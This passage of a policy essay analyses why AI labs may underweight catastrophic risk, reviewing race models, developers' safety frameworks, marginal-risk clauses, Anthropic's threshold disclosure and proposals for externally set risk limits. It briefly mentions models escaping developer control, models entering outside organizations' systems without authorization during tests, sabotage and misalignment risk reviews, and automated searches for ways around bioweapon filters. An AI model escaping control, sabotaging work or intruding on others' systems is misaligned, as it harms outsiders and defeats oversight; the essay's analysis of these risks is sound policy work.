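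In Gan's main scenario, racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. The gap has two causes, the contest for the prize and each lab's failure to count all of its own hazard. Removing only the contest lowers the chance to 12 percent, while removing only the undercounting lowers it to 33 percent. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause he removes first, because the two multiply each other. A lab that bears a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

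Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as a scenario rather than an estimate. When he uses 25 percent instead, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, so uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause. He also chose the contest's strength so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. His figures are therefore better evidence that both causes matter than of how much each one matters.

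Gan calculates that if one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule and the other two responded in their own interest, the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point cut is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but the marginal-risk argument can suggest that one lab's slowing down would not reduce the risk at all. If every lab instead raised safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to about 54 percent, because the labs would also put more into capability research. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which audits safety without limiting speed, could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

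Even under the common rule in Gan's model, the labs choose the pace that is best for their combined stakes, not for the public. Gan leaves out consumers' gains and any losses beyond those stakes. A rule that counted deaths outside the industry might well be stricter.

A little evidence suggests that people behave roughly as race models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which brought faster progress but more risk. Falling behind drove participants to choose unsafe development, even though they bore the risk themselves. Company boards may decide differently from paired volunteers, but the result makes the models harder to dismiss as purely theoretical.

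### Losses that come back to the firm

The premise that a company counts only part of the public's loss is the one most open to attack. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) gave NIST recommendations on catastrophic risk while the agency was preparing the AI RMF. They point out that large harm to society can also hurt the organization through its reputation, sales or liabilities. They argue that companies should therefore include such risks in their assessments, even when the risks seem outside the usual scope.

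An organization can lose a lot from the everyday harms it causes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the AI does something unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the provider invests in safety to earn the higher fees. Competition among the customers generally increases this investment. When a harm is small, a company can even lose more in sales from one widely reported mistake than the victim lost.

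But the model in that paper does not cover catastrophic risks, where the rebound is limited by how much a firm can lose. In the table of safety spending above, the firm that is worth $1 trillion and counts a $1 trillion loss already expects the strongest possible rebound, in which customers leave, courts take everything, and the shares become worthless. It still accepts ten times the risk it should. The rebound explains why the firm spends $2.3 billion on safety rather than nothing. To close the rest of the gap, the firm would have to lose another dollar for every further dollar the public lost, which is impossible once it has lost everything.

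Barrett and colleagues therefore give a company good reason to put catastrophes in its risk register, but the company's own losses are a poor measure of how much weight those catastrophes should get.

### Owners and staff who would suffer too

Perhaps the people who run AI companies would count a catastrophe fully, because it could kill them or their families too.

For most catastrophes, counting the deaths of an organization's own staff adds very little to its calculation. A disaster that killed a million people at random worldwide would kill about one person in 8,000, so a company with 10,000 employees would lose about one of them on average. The staff might grieve over the other deaths, but that would be concern for the public, not self-interest.

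Human extinction is different because everyone at the company would die too. But an executive who considers only her own death counts just one of 8 billion. If she accepts a 1 percent chance of dying for great wealth or a place in history, and the same event would kill everyone else, her choice causes an expected 80 million deaths among people who get neither.

Polborn recounts that physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Many people would ignore a risk that small if it threatened only themselves. But with roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million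 chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. Polborn regards the precision of the calculation as fantasy and suggests that a realistic estimate might have been 1 percent, which would mean 23 million expected deaths.

Arthur Compton set a very low tolerance for the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, so fear of a shared disaster has some effect. Economists disagree about whether that fear would restrain companies in a race, because they disagree about whether one firm's restraint makes the disaster less likely.

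Suppose either of two firms could release a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If one firm waits and its rival releases the system anyway, the chance is still 10 percent. The firm that waited has given up the gains from release and is no safer, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. But if waiting would lead the rival to wait as well, the chance falls to zero, and restraint makes sense even for a selfish firm.

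In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) analyzes a race already under way, in which each competitor assumes the other is speeding up and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. He finds that the severity of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect when competitors deploy, but a worse catastrophe increases the range of cases in which they deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which competitors can settle on mutual restraint when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, because the competitors in their model choose before the race begins.

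Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Risk appears once the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms only race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and when the risk is high, restraint is stable but racing at full speed is not. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that abandons it can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

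Fudenberg and Koh's model is the best formal support for the idea that self-interest is enough to restrain firms, but it has an important gap. In the model, a disaster affects firms only through their own lost profits, however many people die. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the losses to society.

Two firms that can see each other clearly are also an optimistic case. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

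### Benefits that also go to outsiders

AI companies also create benefits they don't collect. For example, patients recover because of a drug that a model helped design, and customers get work done for less than they would have been willing to pay. A company that ignores those benefits could be too cautious.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to release a model that would bring society a total benefit B and an expected harm H. The release is good for society when B is larger than H. The firm keeps a share b of the benefit and bears a share h of the harm, so it releases the model when b · B is larger than h · H. If the two shares are equal, the firm decides correctly, however small they are. It is too bold only when b exceeds h, and too cautious when h exceeds b.

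The economist William Nordhaus estimated in his 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent (rounded here to 2 percent) of the social returns from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion would lose everything in a catastrophe, and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing one.

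| | $10 trillion catastrophe | $100 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm the firm counts | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Firm's share of the harm (h) | 10% | 1% |
| Firm goes ahead if the total benefit exceeds | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Society gains if the total benefit exceeds | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| The firm is | Too cautious | Too bold |

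If the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm, the firm would cancel a model that brought $300 billion of benefits, even though the public would on balance be better off with it. If the catastrophe would cause $100 trillion of harm, the firm would release a model that brought $700 billion of benefits, even though the expected harm is $1 trillion. The firm changes from too cautious to not cautious enough at $50 trillion, where its share of the harm equals its 2 percent share of the benefits. At $10 million a life, $50 trillion corresponds to five million deaths, fewer than the COVID-19 pandemic caused.

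This objection is the most serious of the three. For a risk that would cost the public several times the firm's worth, a self-interested company may already be more careful about releasing a model than the public should want. *Both eyes open* (2023) reaches a related conclusion from a model of private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies. If the risk is low and the advantage of speed is high, society probably prefers that companies take risks. But if the harm to outsiders is large, for example a fifth of the benefit society gets from having new capabilities sooner, private regulation does significantly more good.

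The objection applies only to decisions that give up benefits, such as canceling or delaying a release. Some safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's files, cost the firm money but leave the product as useful as before. The benefit is then the same whether or not the firm pays for the safeguard, so b drops out of the calculation, and the firm spends too little whenever it counts less than the whole harm. The objection partly applies to a filter that blocks dangerous questions but also turns away some honest biologists, because the filter gives up some of the product's benefits.

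The 2 percent is also an average for a whole economy over half a century. A frontier developer might keep less if competition drives prices down, or much more if it comes to dominate its market. If it kept 10 percent, it would switch from too cautious to too bold at $10 trillion instead of $50 trillion. The firm's share of the harm is also uncertain. If it expected to lose only $100 billion because nobody could prove its part in the disaster, it would switch at $5 trillion even if it kept only 2 percent.

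Finally, racing firms gain partly at each other's expense. Suppose a rival would release an equally good and equally dangerous model six months later. By releasing now, the firm gives the public six more months of use, worth $50 billion, and earns $20 billion, mostly from customers who would otherwise have gone to the rival. The firm therefore gains 40 percent of the benefit it adds, compared with Nordhaus's 2 percent. Economists call this business stealing, and the contest in Gan's model consists of it. It makes the firm too eager to release early, even when the potential catastrophe is fairly small. Nordhaus's figure is therefore more useful for judging whether society benefits from AI at all than for judging whether one developer should release its model this month or next.

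Adding up dollars across people also makes the moral assumption that benefits to some people can justify the deaths of others. Cheaper tax returns for a hundred million customers can outweigh a number of deaths in the sum, even though the people who die don't get the savings and weren't asked to accept the risk. Someone who rejects that trade will think companies take too much risk in more cases than the table indicates.

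### Which catastrophes the argument covers

The argument is weakest for disasters that cost less than the firm is worth and can clearly be traced to it. In the earlier example, a developer's model might help someone kill 10,000 people. At $10 million a life, those deaths would cost $100 billion, which a firm worth $1 trillion could pay and survive. Whether the firm counts that loss depends on whether a court or its customers would hold it responsible. They probably would if its model failed on its own in thousands of hospitals, but they might not if a terrorist used the model with other tools to make a weapon. In that case, the firm could leave the loss out of its calculation even if it could afford to pay.

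If a catastrophe costs several times what a firm is worth, a selfish firm will buy too few of the safeguards that do not reduce its model's usefulness, by a factor that grows with the size of the loss. It is less clear whether the firm will also release models it shouldn't. A monopolist that keeps little of a model's benefit might be too cautious about releasing it, while a firm trying to beat a rival to market is more likely to be too bold.

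When a catastrophe would cause more than roughly $50 trillion in harm, as a severe pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI could, a firm worth $1 trillion takes too much risk in its decisions about releases as well as safeguards, unless it keeps a smaller share of the benefit than Nordhaus's average. The prospect of its own collapse would not change its calculation much, because the calculation already includes the loss of everything the firm has. In these cases, rivals can also use the shared disaster as a reason to go ahead.

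A person judging a real framework can apply this analysis without solving equations by asking the company for three numbers: the total loss it assumed for everyone, the most it expects to lose itself, and how much of its expected profit would otherwise go to a competitor. If the company has only the second number, its risk tolerance measures only how much risk its shareholders can bear.

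## What AI developers' own risk tolerances show

A direct test of the underweighting argument would compare the probability of catastrophe a developer accepts with the probability the public would accept. Developers have not said what probability they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve AI companies and found none that expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

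The test therefore has to be indirect. If the argument is right, companies that set their own limits would likely keep them vague or easy to change, and loosen them when a rival gets ahead. But a company that honestly doesn't know how to estimate the risk might do some of the same things, so this behavior would be only limited evidence for the argument.

### From the Seoul commitments to the current frameworks

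At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Because this was a promise, it went further than NIST's advice to stop, but the companies would choose the thresholds themselves.

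By the time Stelling and colleagues did their study, twelve companies had published frameworks. Six other signatories, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, had neither signed nor published anything.

The limits in these frameworks are mostly capability thresholds, which require the company to add stronger safeguards or stop once a model can do something dangerous. A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the company accepts, because that depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose two companies promise to add filters once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. One company's filters stop 90 percent of attempts and the other's stop 99.9 percent. Both companies have kept their promise, but the first company's filters let through a hundred times as many attempts.

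Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Two of the policy's thresholds concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research. For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make users significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic does not quantify "strong" or "significantly". Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

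Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to outweigh their downsides "from the perspective of the world at large", but it makes that judgment itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

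Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026, with version 3.0. Until then, it had committed to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

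Economists describe the same problem in their race models, and Anthropic draws a similar conclusion. Although it wrote the first self-imposed framework, Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate.

The research organization GovAI gave the change a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

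The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. It draws on Stelling and colleagues and on *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues that quotes the relevant clauses.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
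| Tolerance as probability and harm | No | Size of harm only: death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No; refers to "severe harm" without defining it |
| Whom it protects | The world at large | Anyone at risk of severe harm | Society |
| Who may change it | The company's board, in consultation with the trust | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| If a competitor goes first with weaker safeguards | May use the competitor's risk to justify going ahead, if the board and trust approve | May lower its safeguards if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, but must say so and stay more protective than the competitor | May lower security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |

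OpenAI's definition of severe harm is the most exact of the three, but it doesn't include an acceptable probability. A company that accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such harm each year could use the same definition as one that accepted a 1 in a million chance. Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for acceptable misalignment risk, saying that its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory.

### What the scoring studies found

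Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them under four headings: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within each heading, and each heading counted for a quarter of the total score.

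Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, the average of its scores under the four headings (26, 21, 41 and 49 percent). Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision from its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without inventing anything new.

Meta scored 22 percent on "Setting a risk tolerance", OpenAI 16 percent and xAI 13 percent. The other nine companies, including Anthropic, scored below 10 percent. A company could therefore rank first overall while stating almost nothing about how much risk it would accept.

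The companies scored highest on the criterion that required them only to describe the outcomes they would not accept. Meta scored 75 percent for naming specific catastrophes, such as widespread economic damage from long-running scams. xAI scored 50 percent for a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, though it set no equivalent for loss of control. No company scored above 10 percent on combining severity with probability, and nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about their tolerance.

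The lack of outside guidance is more telling than the lack of a numerical risk tolerance. A company may have no number because nobody knows how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but it can still ask people how large a chance they would accept. Some companies may have consulted outsiders without documenting it, in which case those outsiders can't check whether the company listened.

The exact ranking deserves less weight than the gaps the companies share. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, since other industries took decades to develop such practices, and acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. They put Meta one point above Google DeepMind. On another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind got 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, because that scorecard also covered conduct and research. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company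 that came third. The study covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 has since replaced, though version 3.4 still has no numerical tolerance.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used a more generous test in November 2025. It compared companies' frameworks with the EU code of practice's demand for clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk. It counted capability thresholds as qualitative limits on risk, so it credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with having such limits. But it noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not explained how they arrived at their thresholds. It found no public framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

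xAI was the exception, with numerical limits on test results. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute pointed out that xAI had not connected these limits to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. If each refusal were independent, a model just at the first limit would have a 64 percent chance of answering at least one of twenty restricted questions. The limit gives no indication of whether that answer would help anyone kill a single person or a million. Putting a number in a framework makes it easier to check, but the number must measure harm before a reader can compare it with what the public would tolerate.

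### How competitors' risks loosen a company's limits

As of October 2025, thirteen organizations had published frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered a model's marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

Several developers had added or widened these clauses over time. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first frameworks and added one in 2025. Google DeepMind later removed its broadest wording but kept some comparisons with rivals.

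Williams and colleagues note that this would look odd in other industries. An airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The clauses rest on the same reasoning as the earlier example of five developers, in which one more release added no risk because equally dangerous models were already available. Williams and colleagues show how much this reasoning depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, it holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. For example, a would-be poisoner who has heard of only one famous chatbot becomes more dangerous if its developer removes its filters, even if an obscure rival already has none.

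The reasoning is weaker still for loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control. A second such model could double the chance of an escape. With five models, the chance that at least one escapes is about 4.9 percent if the risks are independent, even though each developer can point to four others taking the same risk.

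A developer also has to know what its competitors are doing. It may overestimate a rival's model from a boastful press release, or underestimate safeguards that the rival keeps secret. Both mistakes lead it to lower its own protections when it shouldn't.

Risk can build up gradually even when companies compare risks accurately, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent, and every company regards a relative increase of 10 percent as too small to matter. Over a year, six companies each relax their safeguards twice. Each change raises the risk by 10 percent, and the company compares the new risk only with the risk just before the change. After all twelve changes, the chance is 0.5 × 1.1¹², or about 1.6 percent, which is more than triple the original risk.

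The moving baseline causes the problem here. If the companies had measured every change against the original 0.5 percent, the second step would have broken the limit by bringing the total increase to 21 percent. A marginal-risk clause can prevent this by setting a fixed date for the comparison.

Anthropic's current policy adds some protections that its older clause lacked. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, and the company must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

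Anthropic has also committed to stricter limits in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

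These commitments apply when Anthropic has a comfortable lead and when its rivals are careful. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic keeps the option to pause but does not promise to do so. Economists' race models predict the most danger in that situation.

### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare look at what a developer does when it reaches one of its own risk thresholds. This threshold concerned AI that automates AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, with further acceleration likely.

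*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the disclosure through three versions of Anthropic's share filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own.

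The threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings with outside review. It recommends much stricter standards for the industry. One of these, which Anthropic has not promised to meet alone, is that a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious employee with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

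Anthropic could have waited for benchmark results to confirm the acceleration, so its decision to act on a forecast counts in its favor. But it had also rewritten the threshold on 8 July, while approaching it. The revision made clear that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than the pace without AI's help. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had been hard to define. That may be a good reason, but a company under an externally set limit would normally have to convince someone else of it.

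METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

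METR had already reviewed the same report's section on misalignment in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

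A risk can be low even if the argument that it is low is inadequate. A driver who has never checked his brakes will probably get home, but that doesn't show he was careful. If Anthropic's models were safe mostly because they were not yet capable of much harm, that protection will weaken as the models become more capable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also makes the company's risk tolerance hard to judge, because the headings of its main claims give the risk in words. For instance, unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is described as "very unlikely", which one reader could take to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, a 500-fold difference.

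### Outsiders in the 2026 incidents and the share prospectus

In the four cases that Anthropic disclosed before the White House Accord, the company decided to run the tests and chose how securely to isolate them. The organizations whose systems its models entered without authorization had no say in either decision.

These incidents are small examples of an externality, but they are weaker evidence about tolerance for catastrophe. Outsiders can't tell from an accident whether the company accepted too much risk or misjudged it. Which safeguard failed still matters. Properly isolating a test environment takes nothing away from customers, so it is the kind of safeguard a self-interested company is most likely to underspend on.

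Anthropic told investors about much larger harms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company added that insurers, perhaps the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

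The passages that Ortutay quotes resemble the risk register described earlier because they present a catastrophe for the public as a cause of losses for shareholders. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that this could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm and "could adversely affect our business".

American securities law requires a company to tell investors what could hurt their investment, which for an AI developer includes describing a possible catastrophe at length. The filing's focus on investors is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic cares only about its shareholders, and the founders' letter in the same filing describes avoiding AI's dangers as a large part of the company's purpose. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI companies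 should have to produce a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has informally put the probability that AI destroys humanity, the largest of those risks, at between 10 and 25 percent. Arthur Compton's limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere was about three in a million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Amodei's covers AI from every developer and is an estimate rather than a limit. He could also believe, without contradiction, that his company, Anthropic, lowers the total risk. But if he can estimate the total, Anthropic could also state how much risk it is willing to add.

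### How well documents predict conduct

This record can also be read more favorably, because SaferAI's scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it writes. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections against misuse and theft before it had determined whether the model needed them, although no law required it to do so. In early 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy required such a report. Anthropic thought this conclusion had become too subjective to rely on alone.

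Anthropic also met one of its voluntary safety goals before the target date of 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological weapons, and by 6 October 2026 the system matched or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to do the same work. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it.

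A self-interested company might have done these things to please customers or avoid regulation, so they don't show that it considered the full loss to the public. But they do show that a company can be cautious without stating a risk tolerance.

Companies can also fall short of their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits), though it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. A month later, xAI published a final framework that omitted the capability thresholds in its earlier draft. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks.

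Some changes are harder to interpret. In 2024, Anthropic reported completing a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level did not depend on them. Either change could be a sensible correction or a limit loosened under pressure, and as Stelling and colleagues note, outsiders can't easily tell which without a clear justification for each revision. Anthropic publishes its reasons, which helps, but it is the only judge of whether they are good enough.

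In September 2026, leaders of AI companies supported a slowdown, which is also evidence against indifference. If they cared only about winning, they would have little reason to ask for a rule that bound them too. But a worried company would do the same in Gan's race model, where the labs would all gain from a common rule and still race without one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it will not slow the frontier on its own. The leaders' calls therefore suggest that rivalry keeps development faster than the leaders would like. The calls are weaker evidence about whether a pace they chose together would be slow enough for everyone else.

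An outsider can't tell from a published framework whether a company accepts a high risk or believes its risk is low. Suppose a developer rejects a safeguard that costs $500 million and would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If its staff expect a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, the safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected losses, and the company is underweighting the public's loss. If they expect a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, it would prevent only $100 million, and the refusal is reasonable. The framework would look the same in both cases, so an outsider would need to know what estimate the staff gave the executives and whose losses the executives counted when they rejected the safeguard.

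## Setting the tolerance outside the organization

If a public body set the acceptable level of risk in advance, an AI company could no longer choose its own, and outsiders would only have to check the company's estimate of its risk.

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared older dangerous industries (nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation) and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk. Companies then have to prove that they meet it, and inspectors keep checking. Governments often made these rules only after people had died. For example, Congress passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed.

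To do the same for AI, someone needs the authority to set a limit and has to choose a number. The limit then has to be divided among the models that create the risk, and each model's share has to be converted into something a tester can measure.

### Who should choose

How much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits is partly a moral question, and knowing how a model works doesn't entitle a company to answer it for everyone else. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set these limits. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) agree in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, provided that regulators use a democratically legitimate process. Until regulators do so, they want developers to publish their own tolerances and consult the public about them.

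Other experts are less keen on letting governments alone set the tolerance. For Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in autumn 2024. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, one of the lowest scores in the survey. The same statement about governments averaged −0.42. The experts preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected, which averaged 1.08.

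Most of those invited did not take part, and many invitations went to a network of policy experts at the OECD, so the exact scores don't matter much. But the experts clearly rejected companies as sole judges. A panel also needs a way to decide when its members disagree, and someone with legal power to enforce the result. The experts seem to have wanted enforcement too, since they gave 1.46 to the statement that thresholds should be enforceable.

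Most Americans also want someone other than the companies to set the rules. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, most said federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards, as Lange reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. These answers support an outside limit but not a particular number, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

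Four kinds of body could contribute to that decision, and none has both a strong claim to make it and the knowledge it requires.

| | Claim to decide for the public | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strongest, because voters can remove its members | Few technical staff, and slow to revise a number |
| Regulator | Comes from the legislature, and is stronger if the regulator consults the public | Can hire specialists, demand company data and use secret intelligence about attackers |
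| Standards body | Weak, because many members work for the companies concerned | Strong on methods of testing |
| Public consultation | Direct, though the people who respond may be unusual | Good evidence about what people will accept, poor evidence about models |

Three institutions can sensibly share this work. A legislature can decide how cautious the country should be, a regulator can turn that into a number after consulting the public, and a standards body can write the tests. American nuclear safety developed in roughly this way. Congress required "adequate protection" of the public, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later put that into figures.

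The companies might still end up controlling the regulator, which economists call capture. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 percent of adults said the AI industry's proposed regulations were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9 percent said they were mainly to protect the public. When President Trump announced the White House Accord, he said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that in 2025, AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with him. The donations don't show that companies would control such a board, but they are a good reason to care who appoints its members.

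Publishing the risk limit gives some protection against regulatory capture, because a regulator can then weaken it only in public. But a captured regulator could keep the limit and accept implausibly low risk estimates from companies. The people who check the estimates therefore need to be as independent as the people who set the limit.

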